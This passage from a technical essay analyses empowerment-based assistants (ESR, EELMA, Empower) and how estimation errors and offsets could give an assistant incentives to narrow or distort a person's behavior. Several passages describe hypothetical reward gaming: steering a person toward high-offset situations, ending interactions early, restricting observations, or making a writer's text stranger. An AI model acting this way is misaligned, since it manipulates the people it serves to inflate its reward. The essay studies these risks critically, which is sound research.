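| 0% | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |

The estimate is highest when about one in nine presses is on an unlearned button. Mohamed and Rezende derived the general rule that, for a fixed decoder, the best distribution gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the average log-probability the decoder assigns to it. With their entropy weighting set to 1, a learned button gets a weight of 1 and an unlearned one gets 1/8. There are four of each, so the unlearned buttons get 0.5 of the total weight of 4.5.

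Complete abandonment is therefore not the best outcome for an assistant that maximizes this estimate, although it scores higher than even use. If someone retrained the decoder, it could also learn the missing colors from the occasional presses.

The size of the effect depends on how badly the decoder guesses. When an unfamiliar lamp lights, a better decoder would rule out the four learned buttons and guess evenly among the other four. Each press of those four would then subtract 2 bits instead of 3. Using all eight buttons equally would score 2 bits, the same as using only the learned ones, so giving up the other four entirely would gain nothing. Cutting those four back to a combined one press in five would still raise the estimate to about 2.32 bits. A decoder that is confident and wrong lowers the estimate more than one that guesses evenly, because the penalty grows without limit as the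 probability it gives the true action approaches zero.

More data does not always remove this general kind of bias. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, showed that one version of a skill-learning method has a biased reward whenever the environment is random, and that training on this reward converges to a suboptimal result.

### Agents that avoid unfamiliar states

The closest precedent comes from research on machines that learn skills without being given a task. In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), an agent picks an option, meaning a way of behaving, and follows it until it ends. A decoder, called a discriminator in this literature, then guesses the option from the starting and final states. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator assigned to the right option, minus the logarithm of the probability with which the agent picked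 it. On average, this reward is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable options, which the paper identifies with empowerment.

The method discouraged exploration. When the agent reaches a new state, the discriminator has not yet learned to connect that state with the option that led there, so the agent gets a low reward for finding it. According to *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of such methods, the 2016 paper reported this as its main problem. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) shows that, with N equally likely skills, the reward is log N for a familiar state that only one skill visits and zero for an unseen state where the discriminator considers every skill equally likely. With 128 skills, the reward for the familiar state is 7 bits.

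Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, named the problem pessimistic exploration and traced it to the reward treating two kinds of uncertainty alike. A discriminator may be uncertain because several skills lead to the same state, in which case a low reward is right. It may also be uncertain because it has too little data about the state. More visits would supply the data, but the low reward discourages the agent from returning. In the earlier example, the loose switch causes the first kind of uncertainty and the unlearned lamps cause the second.

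Their remedy, called DISDAIN, trains several discriminators from different random starting points and gives the agent a bonus where their predictions differ. The bonus is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. For example, if one of two discriminators assigns probability 1 to skill 1 and the other assigns probability 1 to skill 2, their averaged prediction is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so the bonus is 1 bit. If both assign the two skills equal probability, as they should when the skills overlap, the averaged and separate entropies are all 1 bit and the bonus is 0. With enough data, the discriminators' predictions converge and the bonus disappears.

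Strouse and colleagues first tested the DISDAIN bonus in Four Rooms, a grid of 104 cells in which the agent starts in the top left corner and takes 20 steps. It can reach 103 of the cells in that time, so it can learn at most 103 skills that end in different places. Without the bonus, agents learned no more than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With the bonus and two discriminators, they explored all four rooms and learned roughly three times as many skills, about 90 in the best runs. Using two discriminators without the bonus helped only a little, so most of the gain came from the bonus.

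Strouse and colleagues calculated the number of skills from the average reward, so it partly reflects the discriminator's performance. They therefore also tested whether the learned skills could reach chosen cells, and agents with more skills did better. In Four Rooms, a simpler bonus for cells where the agent had rarely ended up worked about as well as DISDAIN. Both bonuses slowed learning and made it more variable. The reported averages cover only the best ten of twenty runs for each method.

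The tests on 57 Atari video games used 40 discriminators and 64 possible skills, and the agent saw only the screen. DISDAIN increased the number of skills on 52 games, but by more than five on only 18 and by more than ten on only six. Using several discriminators without the bonus increased it on 35 games. Random network distillation, a widely used general bonus for novelty, increased it on 28, about what chance would produce. The problem therefore exists well beyond toy grids, although DISDAIN brought only a small gain on most games.

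They found it helpful in their implementation to replace each negative reward with zero, and at first argued that this brought the bound closer to the truth. They later withdrew the argument, because it holds for a negative average but not for individual rewards. Anyone who uses this as a simple repair for a decoder's score can get a positive estimate for a person who has no influence. Suppose a person chooses between two equally likely actions, neither of which has any effect, and a decoder assigns 90 percent probability to one of them at random. When the decoder is right, the reward is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. When it is wrong, the reward of −2.32 bits becomes zero. The decoder is right half the time, so the average is about 0.42 bits.

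### Later work on skill discovery

Robotics researchers soon adopted the remedy. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) used the same kind of ensemble and described how training can stall at the start. Until the skills differ, the discriminator cannot tell them apart, so it gives no useful reward, and without that reward training does not push the skills to differ.

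*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) criticized DISDAIN because its bonus can run out. Once some skills have visited a region often enough for the discriminators to agree about it, no bonus remains there for the other skills. If all the skills begin in one easy corner, they can use up the bonus there and stay in that corner.

Methods that keep the discriminator's reward still have the underlying problem. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025), a paper on generating training data for robots, argues that a policy that moves from a familiar state to an unseen one immediately loses a positive bonus and gets roughly nothing in return, while any reward from the task comes much later. The policy therefore stays in a narrow set of states that are easy for the discriminator.

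Other researchers changed the objective. The methods that *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) builds on express the mutual information as H(S) − H(S | Z), where S is the state and Z is the skill, and explicitly increase the variety of states visited. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) also aims for skills that together cover as much of the environment as possible, and reports better exploration than earlier methods. In one of its illustrations, four skills each stay in a single cell of a maze. A perfect discriminator identifies every skill, so they already earn the maximum of 2 bits while covering only four cells.

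Better discriminators cannot fix that, because the exact objective is already satisfied. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves a stronger point about DIAYN, a popular 2019 method that rewards identifiable skills and random actions. In its example, the agent is in one of two possible worlds and can take an action that leads to a reading state. Skills can instead go straight to states that serve only as labels, which makes them perfectly identifiable, and act at random there. The paper proves that reading is strictly better for exploration than the behavior of any set of skills that maximizes the objective. Discriminator error did cause narrow behavior in this field, but removing it left another cause in the objective itself.

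### Narrowing someone else's behavior

In all of this work, the agent narrows its own behavior, because each low reward during training makes it a little less likely to return to the unfamiliar state. A person who presses a button the decoder hasn't learned receives no such penalty. The assistant gets the low score, and it can raise the score only if it can influence what she does, for example by moving a button out of reach or suggesting the usual one. The skill-discovery experiments show that optimizing against a weak decoder can produce narrow behavior, but they provide no evidence that an assistant would succeed in narrowing a person's.

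The person's repertoire is also harder to narrow than that of an agent in Four Rooms, because she has her own reasons for acting. The agent's only reason to enter the other three rooms is the reward, so it stays away when the reward there is low. Someone who wants a blue light will press blue however well the decoder guesses her action, and her presses will keep supplying data.

The assistant also has to learn the person's policy, and errors in what it learns can push its estimate above the true value. In Four Rooms and the Atari games, the experimenters set the skill distribution themselves, so the entropy term was exact and only the discriminator could be wrong.

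The remedy does not carry over easily to an assistant either. An agent that earns a bonus for disagreement goes somewhere new, which improves the discriminator's data. An assistant with the same bonus would be rewarded whenever the person did something its decoders could not yet identify, so it would have a reason to steer her away from her habits, whether or not she liked them.

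## Contrastive estimators and the ESR assistant

A decoder infers which action caused a result. Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), the assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead estimates how much more likely a future state becomes once the person's action is known. ESR does not infer the action or use a separate model of the person's policy, but its estimate can err in the same two directions as a decoder's. The estimate also includes an unknown offset that training does not determine.

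### Learning to recognize the true future

ESR learns from pairs, each made up of a situation with the action taken in it and a state that followed after the random wait. Training uses N pairs at a time. For each action, it adjusts the estimator to score the future state that actually followed higher than the future states from the other pairs. It then does the reverse, adjusting the estimator to score the action that led to each future state higher than the other actions.

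If xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the i-th situation and action, and yⱼ represents the j-th future, the score of a match is the inner product xᵢ·yⱼ. Training maximizes

Σᵢ [ log( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ].

Each fraction is the probability that the estimator gives to the right match. This is a two-sided version of InfoNCE, a common contrastive objective from 2018. The best possible score, in bits, is

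log₂ [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺) ] + a constant,

which compares how likely the future is after this action with how likely it is in general.

On the four-button panel, with the constant at zero, pressing red and seeing the red lamp scores 2 bits if the person uses the buttons equally often, because the lamp's probability rises from one quarter to 1. If she presses red 97 percent of the time and each other button 1 percent, the same match scores about 0.04 bits, since the red lamp was likely anyway, while pressing blue and seeing the blue lamp scores 6.64 bits.

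### From two scores to a reward

In most situations, much of the future is predictable from the present. Someone in a kitchen will probably still be there a minute later whatever she does next, and an assistant should not credit her action for that. ESR therefore learns two scores and subtracts one from the other.

It uses three representations. φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the situation, the assistant's action and the person's action. φ′(s, a_R) leaves out the person's action. ψ(s⁺) represents the future state. After ideal training,

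with-action score = φ·ψ = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺) ] − log C₁

without-action score = φ′·ψ = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R) / P(s⁺) ] − log C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are unknown constants. The assistant's reward is the difference:

(φ − φ′)·ψ = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R) ] + log(C₂/C₁).

Averaged over what the person does and what follows, the first term on the right is her effective empowerment in that situation.

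The method then repeats three steps. It records the person and the assistant acting together for a while, updates the three representations on the stored data, and trains the assistant by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to earn more of the reward above. Myers and colleagues found that giving the representations the assistant's action helped considerably in the harder tasks, probably because knowing what both parties did makes the future easier to recognize.

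The person's policy affects the estimate through the without-action score. When her action is unknown, the probability of a future is the average of its probabilities under each action she might take, weighted by how often she takes that action. If she narrows her repertoire, the true without-action probabilities change, and ESR has to relearn them.

### Which errors raise the score

Each score implies a set of probabilities for the future, and those probabilities may be wrong. If we measure each error as a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real probabilities, as before, the average reward is

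true mutual information + without-action error − with-action error + offset.

So an estimator overstates her influence if it predicts badly without her action, and understates it if it predicts badly with her action. These errors have the same effects as the policy model's error and the decoder's error, respectively, in the previous section.

The eight-button panel even gives the same numbers. Suppose ESR has learned the colors of four buttons and, after any other press, assigns each lamp its overall frequency. With the offset at zero, her score rises from 1.5 bits to 3 when she gives up the four unlearned buttons, then falls to the correct 2 once ESR refits.

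If she narrows to one learned button, she also scores 3 bits before the refit, though her true score is zero. ESR refits as it goes, which helps protect against this, but it refits on stored data. If half of the stored presses date from before the habit, her lamp makes up 56 percent of the data and each press still scores 0.83 bits. The excess disappears only once the old presses are gone from the stored data.

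Refitting helps less with errors in the with-action score. ESR learns where an action leads from examples of it, so this score will usually be least accurate for actions she seldom takes. If she stops taking them, the estimate can rise even when the without-action score is up to date.

### The constants that training leaves open

Adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities in the training objective, so the data cannot determine the overall level of the scores. The problem is worse with a one-sided objective, which only requires picking the true future from a list. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) gives the best score as the log-ratio plus an arbitrary function of the starting point. In ESR's terms, every combination of situation and action could have its own offset. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Contrastive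 Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that such scores do not directly give mutual information.

ESR's two-sided objective removes most of this freedom, because an offset that differed between actions would distort the reverse task, where the estimator has to pick the right action for a given future. A perfectly trained ESR therefore has only one unknown constant per score, as Myers and colleagues assume.

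They argue that these constants don't matter because the best assistant policy is the same with or without them. That is right as long as the constants are fixed and the assistant cannot change the length of an interaction. With a discount factor of 0.9, an offset of 1 bit per step adds 10 bits to the value of every policy over an endless interaction, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But if the assistant could end the interaction early, a negative offset would give it a reason to do so.

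The constants can also drift as ESR refits, and the person may change at the same time. Suppose she goes from using four buttons equally to pressing red 97 percent of the time, while the offset log₂(C₂/C₁) rises by 2 bits. Her effective empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.24, but the logged reward rises from 2 to 2.24, so anyone who relied on the log would think she had gained control.

This drift does not by itself reward the assistant for narrowing the person's behavior, because the shared offset cancels when the assistant compares two courses of action using the same version of the estimator. The offset would not cancel if a designer stored rewards computed by old versions and trained the assistant on them alongside new ones. After an upward drift, whatever the person and assistant had done recently would then look better than what they did earlier.

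Imperfect training is more worrying, because it can leave different offsets in different situations. The reverse task links the offsets only through the pairs that appear in the data, so it constrains them only weakly for situations that rarely occur. An assistant could then earn reward by steering the person toward a situation with a high offset. This could widen or narrow her repertoire, depending on which situations have high offsets.

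A simple check would expose much of this. With the constants at zero, the ratio P(s⁺ | s, a)/P(s⁺) averages exactly 1 over futures drawn from the whole record. If the ratio implied by the scores for some action averages 4 instead, those scores are 2 bits too high. Ryu and colleagues build a similar correction into training by also letting the estimator answer that none of the candidate futures is the true one. Raising all the scores together would then make the estimator too confident that a true future is present, so the data determine the overall level of the scores. This greatly reduced the bias of their mutual information estimates but did not improve the learned representations for other tasks.

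### Does the log N ceiling apply?

With N candidates, an InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed log N, as *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) proves. The estimate equals log N plus the average log probability assigned to the true match, and a log probability is at most zero. With 256 candidates, the limit is 8 bits.

The estimate also falls short when the true value is no higher than the ceiling. Suppose someone uses the four-button panel evenly and the estimator picks the true lamp from four candidates. It is given the true lamp's color, but each of the other three candidates has a one-in-four chance of being the same color. The best average estimate is about 1.32 bits, although log₂ 4 and the true value are both 2. With 64 candidates, it is about 1.97. Ryu and colleagues state a tighter ceiling, which would limit the estimate here to 1.19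 bits with four candidates. The 1.32-bit average exceeds that limit, so their formula cannot be right in general, but they are right that the estimate always falls short with a finite number of candidates.

ESR's reward is the difference between two scores. Subtracting the values of the two objectives instead can give a much lower estimate. For example, a person might have 1,024 panels, each with its own four lamps, and use every panel and button equally often. Knowing the panel narrows 4,096 possible lamps to four, which is 10 bits of information. Knowing the button too makes it 12 bits, so her press carries 2 bits. With 256 candidates, the best values of the two objectives are about 7.76 and 7.94 bits, which differ by only 0.18 bits. The number of candidates limits these values but not the scores. The right lamp scores 12 bits with the action and 10 without it, and the difference is the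 correct 2 bits plus the unknown offset.

The limit that McAllester and Stratos proved applies only to lower bounds that a method guarantees for any data. With N samples, such a bound can almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), because rare events can greatly change the true value. An event with a probability of 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in N samples. If it doesn't appear, the samples can't show whether it is possible, so the bound has to allow for it.

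This doesn't limit ESR's reward, because ESR has no such guarantee. A large reward may be correct or badly wrong. The entropy of the person's choices provides a better check. If she has six possible actions, each choice can carry at most log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. An average reward above that must come from the offset or from errors in the scores.

### A formula that would reward narrowing

Remark 3.1 in Myers and colleagues' paper, the mistaken description of mutual information discussed earlier, uses the largest divergence of any action's futures instead of the average. The gap between the two widens as a habit strengthens.

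If a person has two actions that each always lead to a different result, and uses one 99 percent of the time and the other 1 percent, the mutual information is 0.08 bits and the largest divergence is 6.64 bits. If the person uses the rarer action only one time in a thousand, the mutual information falls to about 0.01 bits and the largest divergence rises to 9.97 bits.

An assistant that used the formula as its reward would therefore have a strong incentive to encourage a single habit. ESR instead bases its reward on the two scores for what the person did and what followed, so a rare action contributes only as often as the person takes it.

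### What the theorem promises

A theorem supports the hope of Myers and colleagues that raising effective empowerment helps people get what they want. For a discount factor close enough to 1,

√ℰ ≤ (β/e) J,

where ℰ is effective empowerment, J is the reward the person obtains on average over the goals she might have, and e is about 2.718. β measures how strongly she favors better actions. She picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value to her), so a β of zero means that she acts at random.

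The theorem also assumes that every state remains reachable and that her goals are evenly spread, meaning that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely. Few people's goals are spread this way. Someone who uses a kitchen wants dinner far more often than she wants an onion on the floor. The paper says that other distributions of goals would need a correction term favoring the states that people are more likely to want, but it does not derive one.

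Even when the assumptions hold, the inequality only gives a lower bound on J. If β is 5 and ℰ is 0.25 nats, J is at least 0.27. If the assistant raises ℰ to 0.36 nats, the bound rises to 0.33, but the theorem still allows J to fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The paper also doesn't specify how close to 1 the discount factor must be, and its experiments used 0.9.

The proof shows what happens when goals narrow. In the long run, the person's present action can be informative about a distant state only because both depend on her goal. Effective empowerment therefore cannot exceed the information that her actions carry about her goal. If she has only one goal, and everyone knows it, that information is zero. The theorem's floor is then zero too, even if she gets what she wants every day. A floor of zero does not imply that she is worse off, only that the theorem gives no useful bound in her case.

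A person's behavior can also narrow while her goals stay varied. If she wants different things on different days but presses the same button out of habit, she is not choosing actions according to their value. This violates the theorem's assumption about how people choose, so the theorem again gives no guarantee. It therefore cannot show that a rise in ℰ is good for someone whose goals or behavior have become stereotyped, which is the case where a guarantee would be most useful.

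### Blocks and kitchens

The first experiments used a gridworld where the assistant moves blocks out of the way of a simulated person trying to reach a goal. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than AvE, the earlier assistant that Du and colleagues built, but eventually did about as well. In the harder versions, with five, seven and ten blocks, ESR earned clearly more reward than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

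The second set used Overcooked, a cooperative game in which players pass ingredients around a kitchen and deliver dishes. The simulated person was a policy trained to imitate recorded play. Myers and colleagues also tested an assistant that tried to infer the person's reward from behavior.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
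| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

ESR had the highest reward in all three kitchens, between 21 and 40 percent above the random assistant. The random assistant matched or beat AvE in every kitchen and beat reward inference in two, so ESR's lead over those two trained assistants partly reflects how badly they did. The Coordination Ring result is an average over only five training runs.

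One episode shows how the objective can produce useful help. In the ring-shaped kitchen, ESR learned to wait until the person put an onion in an empty pot and then add another onion to the same pot, although filling a different, nearly full pot might have seemed more efficient. By following her lead, the assistant made the state of the kitchen depend more on her choice.

These results are good evidence that the estimate was accurate enough to train a helpful assistant. They provide little evidence about narrowing, because the experiments measured reward and the variety of the person's actions was not reported. The simulated cook also could not have formed a new habit, because it was a policy trained to imitate old recordings. Without retraining, such a policy gives the same action probabilities in the same situation, however long it plays. The assistant could steer the cook into situations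 where the cook acted more predictably, but it could not change how the cook acted in any given situation. A real person might adapt to the assistant over months.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently from their simulations. They also warn that an assistant sharing the person's view of the world might game the reward by restricting what it observes.

### The same estimator applied to language models

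In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) adapted ESR's estimator to text but did not build an assistant. They wanted to know whether a language model's own effective empowerment could indicate how capable it is without anyone having to write test goals.

Their method, EELMA, uses a pretrained text model to turn written observations and actions into lists of numbers, then learns a with-action score and a without-action score, as ESR does. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. EELMA uses the one-sided objective, so each combination of observation and action can have its own offset. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the offsets may not average out, but claim that they vanish as the number of mismatched futures grows. This does not follow from the objective, because an offset multiplies the numerator and every term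 of the denominator by the same amount and so cancels however many futures there are.

EELMA's estimates did fairly well where the researchers could check them. In small gridworlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, they calculated empowerment directly by counting what followed each action. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values, where 1 means that both measures give the same order. EELMA still worked when another model reworded the observations, which made the direct counts unreliable. However, the Tower of Hanoi results are hard to reconcile. The main comparison reports a typical error of 0.127 bits with reworded text, whereas an appendix reports an average estimate of 0.025 bits against a true average of 0.295.

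The team then tested four models on WebArena, a collection of mock websites where models complete tasks. On three of the four sites, estimated empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with the models' reward. On the shopping site there was no clear relation. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39.

These comparisons used a discounted reward, so a model earned less for a success that took more steps. The discounting makes a difference on the mock Reddit site.

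| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 18 of 105 | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 106 | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

o3 completed the most tasks and had the lowest estimate of the three. The measure seems to have tracked quick success better than success. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored well for its poor performance on that site because in about 40 percent of attempts it wandered off to outside websites, including the real Reddit. It had real influence over which pages it saw, but the pages were useless for the task.

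Customer-service tasks also gave a mixed result. For airline requests, the estimate rose with model size, from 0.59 bits for the smallest of three Qwen models to 0.74 for the largest, and ranked the models in the same order as reward. For retail requests, the order reversed. The models passed only 3 to 7 percent of the retail tasks, and the smaller ones made up many different invalid commands that each produced a different error message. Because the behavior-based estimate measures only whether different actions lead to different results, it counted these errors as control and so rewarded useless variety, the opposite of narrowing.

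A test with passwords shows that errors remain even when the estimate is informative. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a site's administration page, and GPT-4o found the credentials and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The estimate identified the important moment, but the exact measure averages zero or more for any action. The negative average must therefore come from errors in the scores or from offsets, and the average alone doesn't show which.

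These correlations compare different models with each other. They don't show that one agent becomes more capable when its estimate rises, and they show even less about a person whose estimate rises because an assistant is working to raise it. None of the models in the study was rewarded for a higher score, so the study could not show whether the relation between empowerment and performance would hold under such a reward.

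## Scoring a writer's text by how predictable it is

ESR uses two learned scores to estimate how much a person's action matters. Empower, a coding assistant that Ellis, Myers and colleagues introduced in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, needs only the surprisal of the programmer's text under an ordinary language model. The programmer appears less empowered the better the model predicts her text. The assistant finds text with low surprisal and learns to write it for her.

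### Completing the obvious

Empower suggests code while a programmer types, and she accepts or rejects each suggestion. It is meant to finish boilerplate and leave the real decisions to her.

The training examples come from finished programs. Ellis and colleagues cut a program at some point and treat everything before the cut as the present situation. A language model then gives each later token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the text before it. The surprisals of successive tokens add up, and the assistant trains on the longest continuation whose total stays below a threshold η. If ℓ₁…ℓₙ is the text before the cut and π̂ is the language model, the length of that continuation is

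i* = the largest i for which −log₂ π̂(ℓₙ₊₁…ℓₙ₊ᵢ | ℓ₁…ℓₙ) < η.

A total surprisal below η bits means the model gave the whole continuation a probability above 2^(−η). One surprising token is enough to end a continuation. If η is 4 bits, the continuation always stops before a token with a probability of 1/20, because that token alone has a surprisal of 4.32 bits.

### From surprisal to empowerment

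Predictability is linked to empowerment by the bound given earlier, which says that effective empowerment cannot exceed H(A | s). Here A is the next token and s is the text so far. Calculating H(A | s) would require the true probability of every token the programmer might type next, which nobody knows. Ellis and colleagues therefore use the surprisal that the language model assigns to the one token she typed. They call this a rough approximation that works well in practice for choosing completions.

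Like the policy model's surprisal earlier, it averages to the entropy of her choice plus the model's error. With S⁺ as the future text, this gives

average surprisal = effective empowerment + H(A | S⁺, s) + model's error.

Neither of the last two terms can be negative, so the average score can be too high but never too low. In the decoder-based estimate, by contrast, the decoder's error lowers the estimate.

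In this setting the middle term is zero. Ellis and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the future state is the text right after she types a token. That text includes the token and so shows what she chose, which makes effective empowerment equal to the full entropy of her choice. Unreliable results lowered the score for the loose switch, but they don't occur here.

But this also means the measure doesn't reflect how much a choice matters. Suppose a programmer is equally likely to call a variable "total" or "result", and equally likely to sort a list or build a lookup table. Each choice carries 1 bit, although the variable's name has no effect on what the program does, while the choice between sorting and a lookup table shapes the next twenty lines. A larger discount factor would not help, because the text keeps every token she typed. Ellis and colleagues expect the assistant to leave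 people the more impactful text, but the derivation shows only that it leaves them the less predictable text. The measure could distinguish the two only if the outcome were something like the program's behavior.

### The unusual writer

Suppose a programmer always calls her loop counter "row", and the language model, trained mostly on code that uses "i", gives "row" a probability of 1/64. Her effective empowerment there is zero because she never writes anything else, but her score is 6 bits. A colleague who picks evenly among four names, each of which the model gives a probability of 1/4, scores only 2 bits. The score therefore ranks the programmer with a fixed habit above the colleague whose choices vary.

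If someone trains the model on her files until it predicts "row", her score falls from 6 bits to about 0, the correct value, even though her writing hasn't changed. Both better model fit and more stereotyped writing therefore lower the score. An assistant rewarded for raising it would have a reason to make her text stranger, and odd spelling would be enough to raise it.

This method can also count a task's requirements as the programmer's decisions. In the experiments, the model was given the code written so far but not the problem the code was meant to solve. If the problem requires the program to print "Game Over", those words may be hard for the model to predict even though the programmer has no say in them. This error is fairly harmless, since the assistant just leaves her to type the words herself.

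### How much is left to write

The threshold converts predictability into a length. The table assumes that every token in a passage has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Surprisal per token | Tokens completed at η = 4 | Tokens completed at η = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0145 bits | 275 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 0.152 bits | 26 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 3 | 0 |

At a probability of 0.5, a fourth token would bring the total to exactly 4 bits, but the rule requires a total below 4 bits.

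If the assistant has learned the rule perfectly at η = 4 and a programmer accepts every completion, typing one token herself between completions, she types one token in 27 in passages where her tokens have probability 0.9 and one in four where they have probability 0.5. The more predictable her writing is, the less of it she types. The same thing happens if her writing doesn't change but a better language model replaces the old one. If the new model raises the probability of her tokens from 0.5 to 0.9, completions lengthen from 3 tokens to 26 at the same threshold.

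If the completion is what the writer would have typed anyway, it only saves her some typing. But a 4-bit threshold can admit a passage that the model considers improbable as a whole. For example, 26 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 6.5 percent. With a 0.32-bit threshold, the joint probability has to be above 80 percent. The lay summary for the ICML 2026 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes the training text as what the model "is confident every human would write". That description fits the 0.32-bit threshold, which Ellis and colleagues used in simulations, much better than the 4-bit threshold they used with people.

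### What the training rewards

Ellis and colleagues chose every completion before training began, and the assistant learned to reproduce them in a single pass over the data. No one worked with the assistant during training, so it could not make a writer more predictable, and it would not have been rewarded if a writer had become so. ESR's reward, by contrast, depends on what happens while the assistant acts alongside a person.

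For training data, Ellis and colleagues took 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and paired each with one attempted solution by Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google. The ICML abstract describes the method as needing only examples of human-written text, but in these experiments the language model wrote the solutions in place of a human.

I think this settles the narrow question about incentives, because a predictability score determines which text the assistant imitates, and the assistant gets no reward for changing the writer.

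### Simulated programmers

The simulated tests used 554 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A language model played the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The table gives the share of problems for which the finished program passed all its tests. The last column is for an assistant trained to reproduce the programmer's next 20 tokens, however predictable they were.

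| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Untrained | Next 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 18.3% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 16.1% | 14.5% |

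Empower had the highest success rate in every row, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. Ellis and colleagues report an average improvement of 192 percent over a supervised baseline, but their detailed results don't support that figure. Over the 20-token baseline, the mean gain across the three assistants is about 117 percent with the Gemma programmer and 98 percent with the Llama programmer. Only the Llama-3.1-8B assistant comes close to 192 percent. With the Llama programmer, the 20-token training also made every assistant worse than no training, so the untrained assistant is the fairer comparison there. An untrained Qwen3-8B that could suggest at most ten tokens reached 19.8 percent in that setting, about one standard error below Empower's 21.8 percent.

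The researchers also scored each correct program by how little the programmer had to read and write, with written tokens weighted five times as heavily as read ones. Empower also scored best on this measure. The measure is a sensible way to estimate saved effort, but it counts every token the programmer doesn't write as a gain, whether the token was boilerplate or expressed a decision. Like the simulated cook in the ESR experiments, these programmers were fixed models and could not form new habits.

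### Eighteen people

The human study randomly assigned each of 18 participants one of two Python problems: simulating a player walking on a grid with lava, or simulating a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants first worked for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew it. One assistant was Empower with η set to 4 bits. The other was the same Llama-3.1-8B model without the Empower training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Ellis and colleagues chose these two because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer them.

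| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 people had this preference. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031, so this is decent evidence from a small group. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The reported p-value for acceptance is 0.0002, which is about the result of treating all of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. One person's decisions are not independent of each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

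The deletion figures favor Empower less than they seem to, because its suggestions were about half as long as the other assistant's. If the suggestions people accepted were of average length, they later deleted about 22 percent of the text they accepted from Empower and 16 percent of what they accepted from the other assistant. Still, 17 of the 18 people said they had to delete Empower's work less often.

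Each participant accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower, totaling roughly 730 characters, and about 21 from the untrained model, totaling roughly 1,690. Empower therefore seems to have left people more to write. A threshold that gives predictable writers longer completions can still produce a restrained assistant, and that restraint may be much of what participants liked.

The ICML abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* keeps the 78 percent preference and the 31 percent higher acceptance rate (8.08 against 6.18), but omits the 38 percent reduction in suggestions, the 192 percent gain and the simulated environment. Neither the 2025 version nor this abstract reports how varied the participants' code was. The study design would not suit measuring this, because everyone wrote the same program three times, always starting without an assistant. By the third attempt, most people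 would be repeating themselves with any assistant.

### Retraining on text written with the assistant

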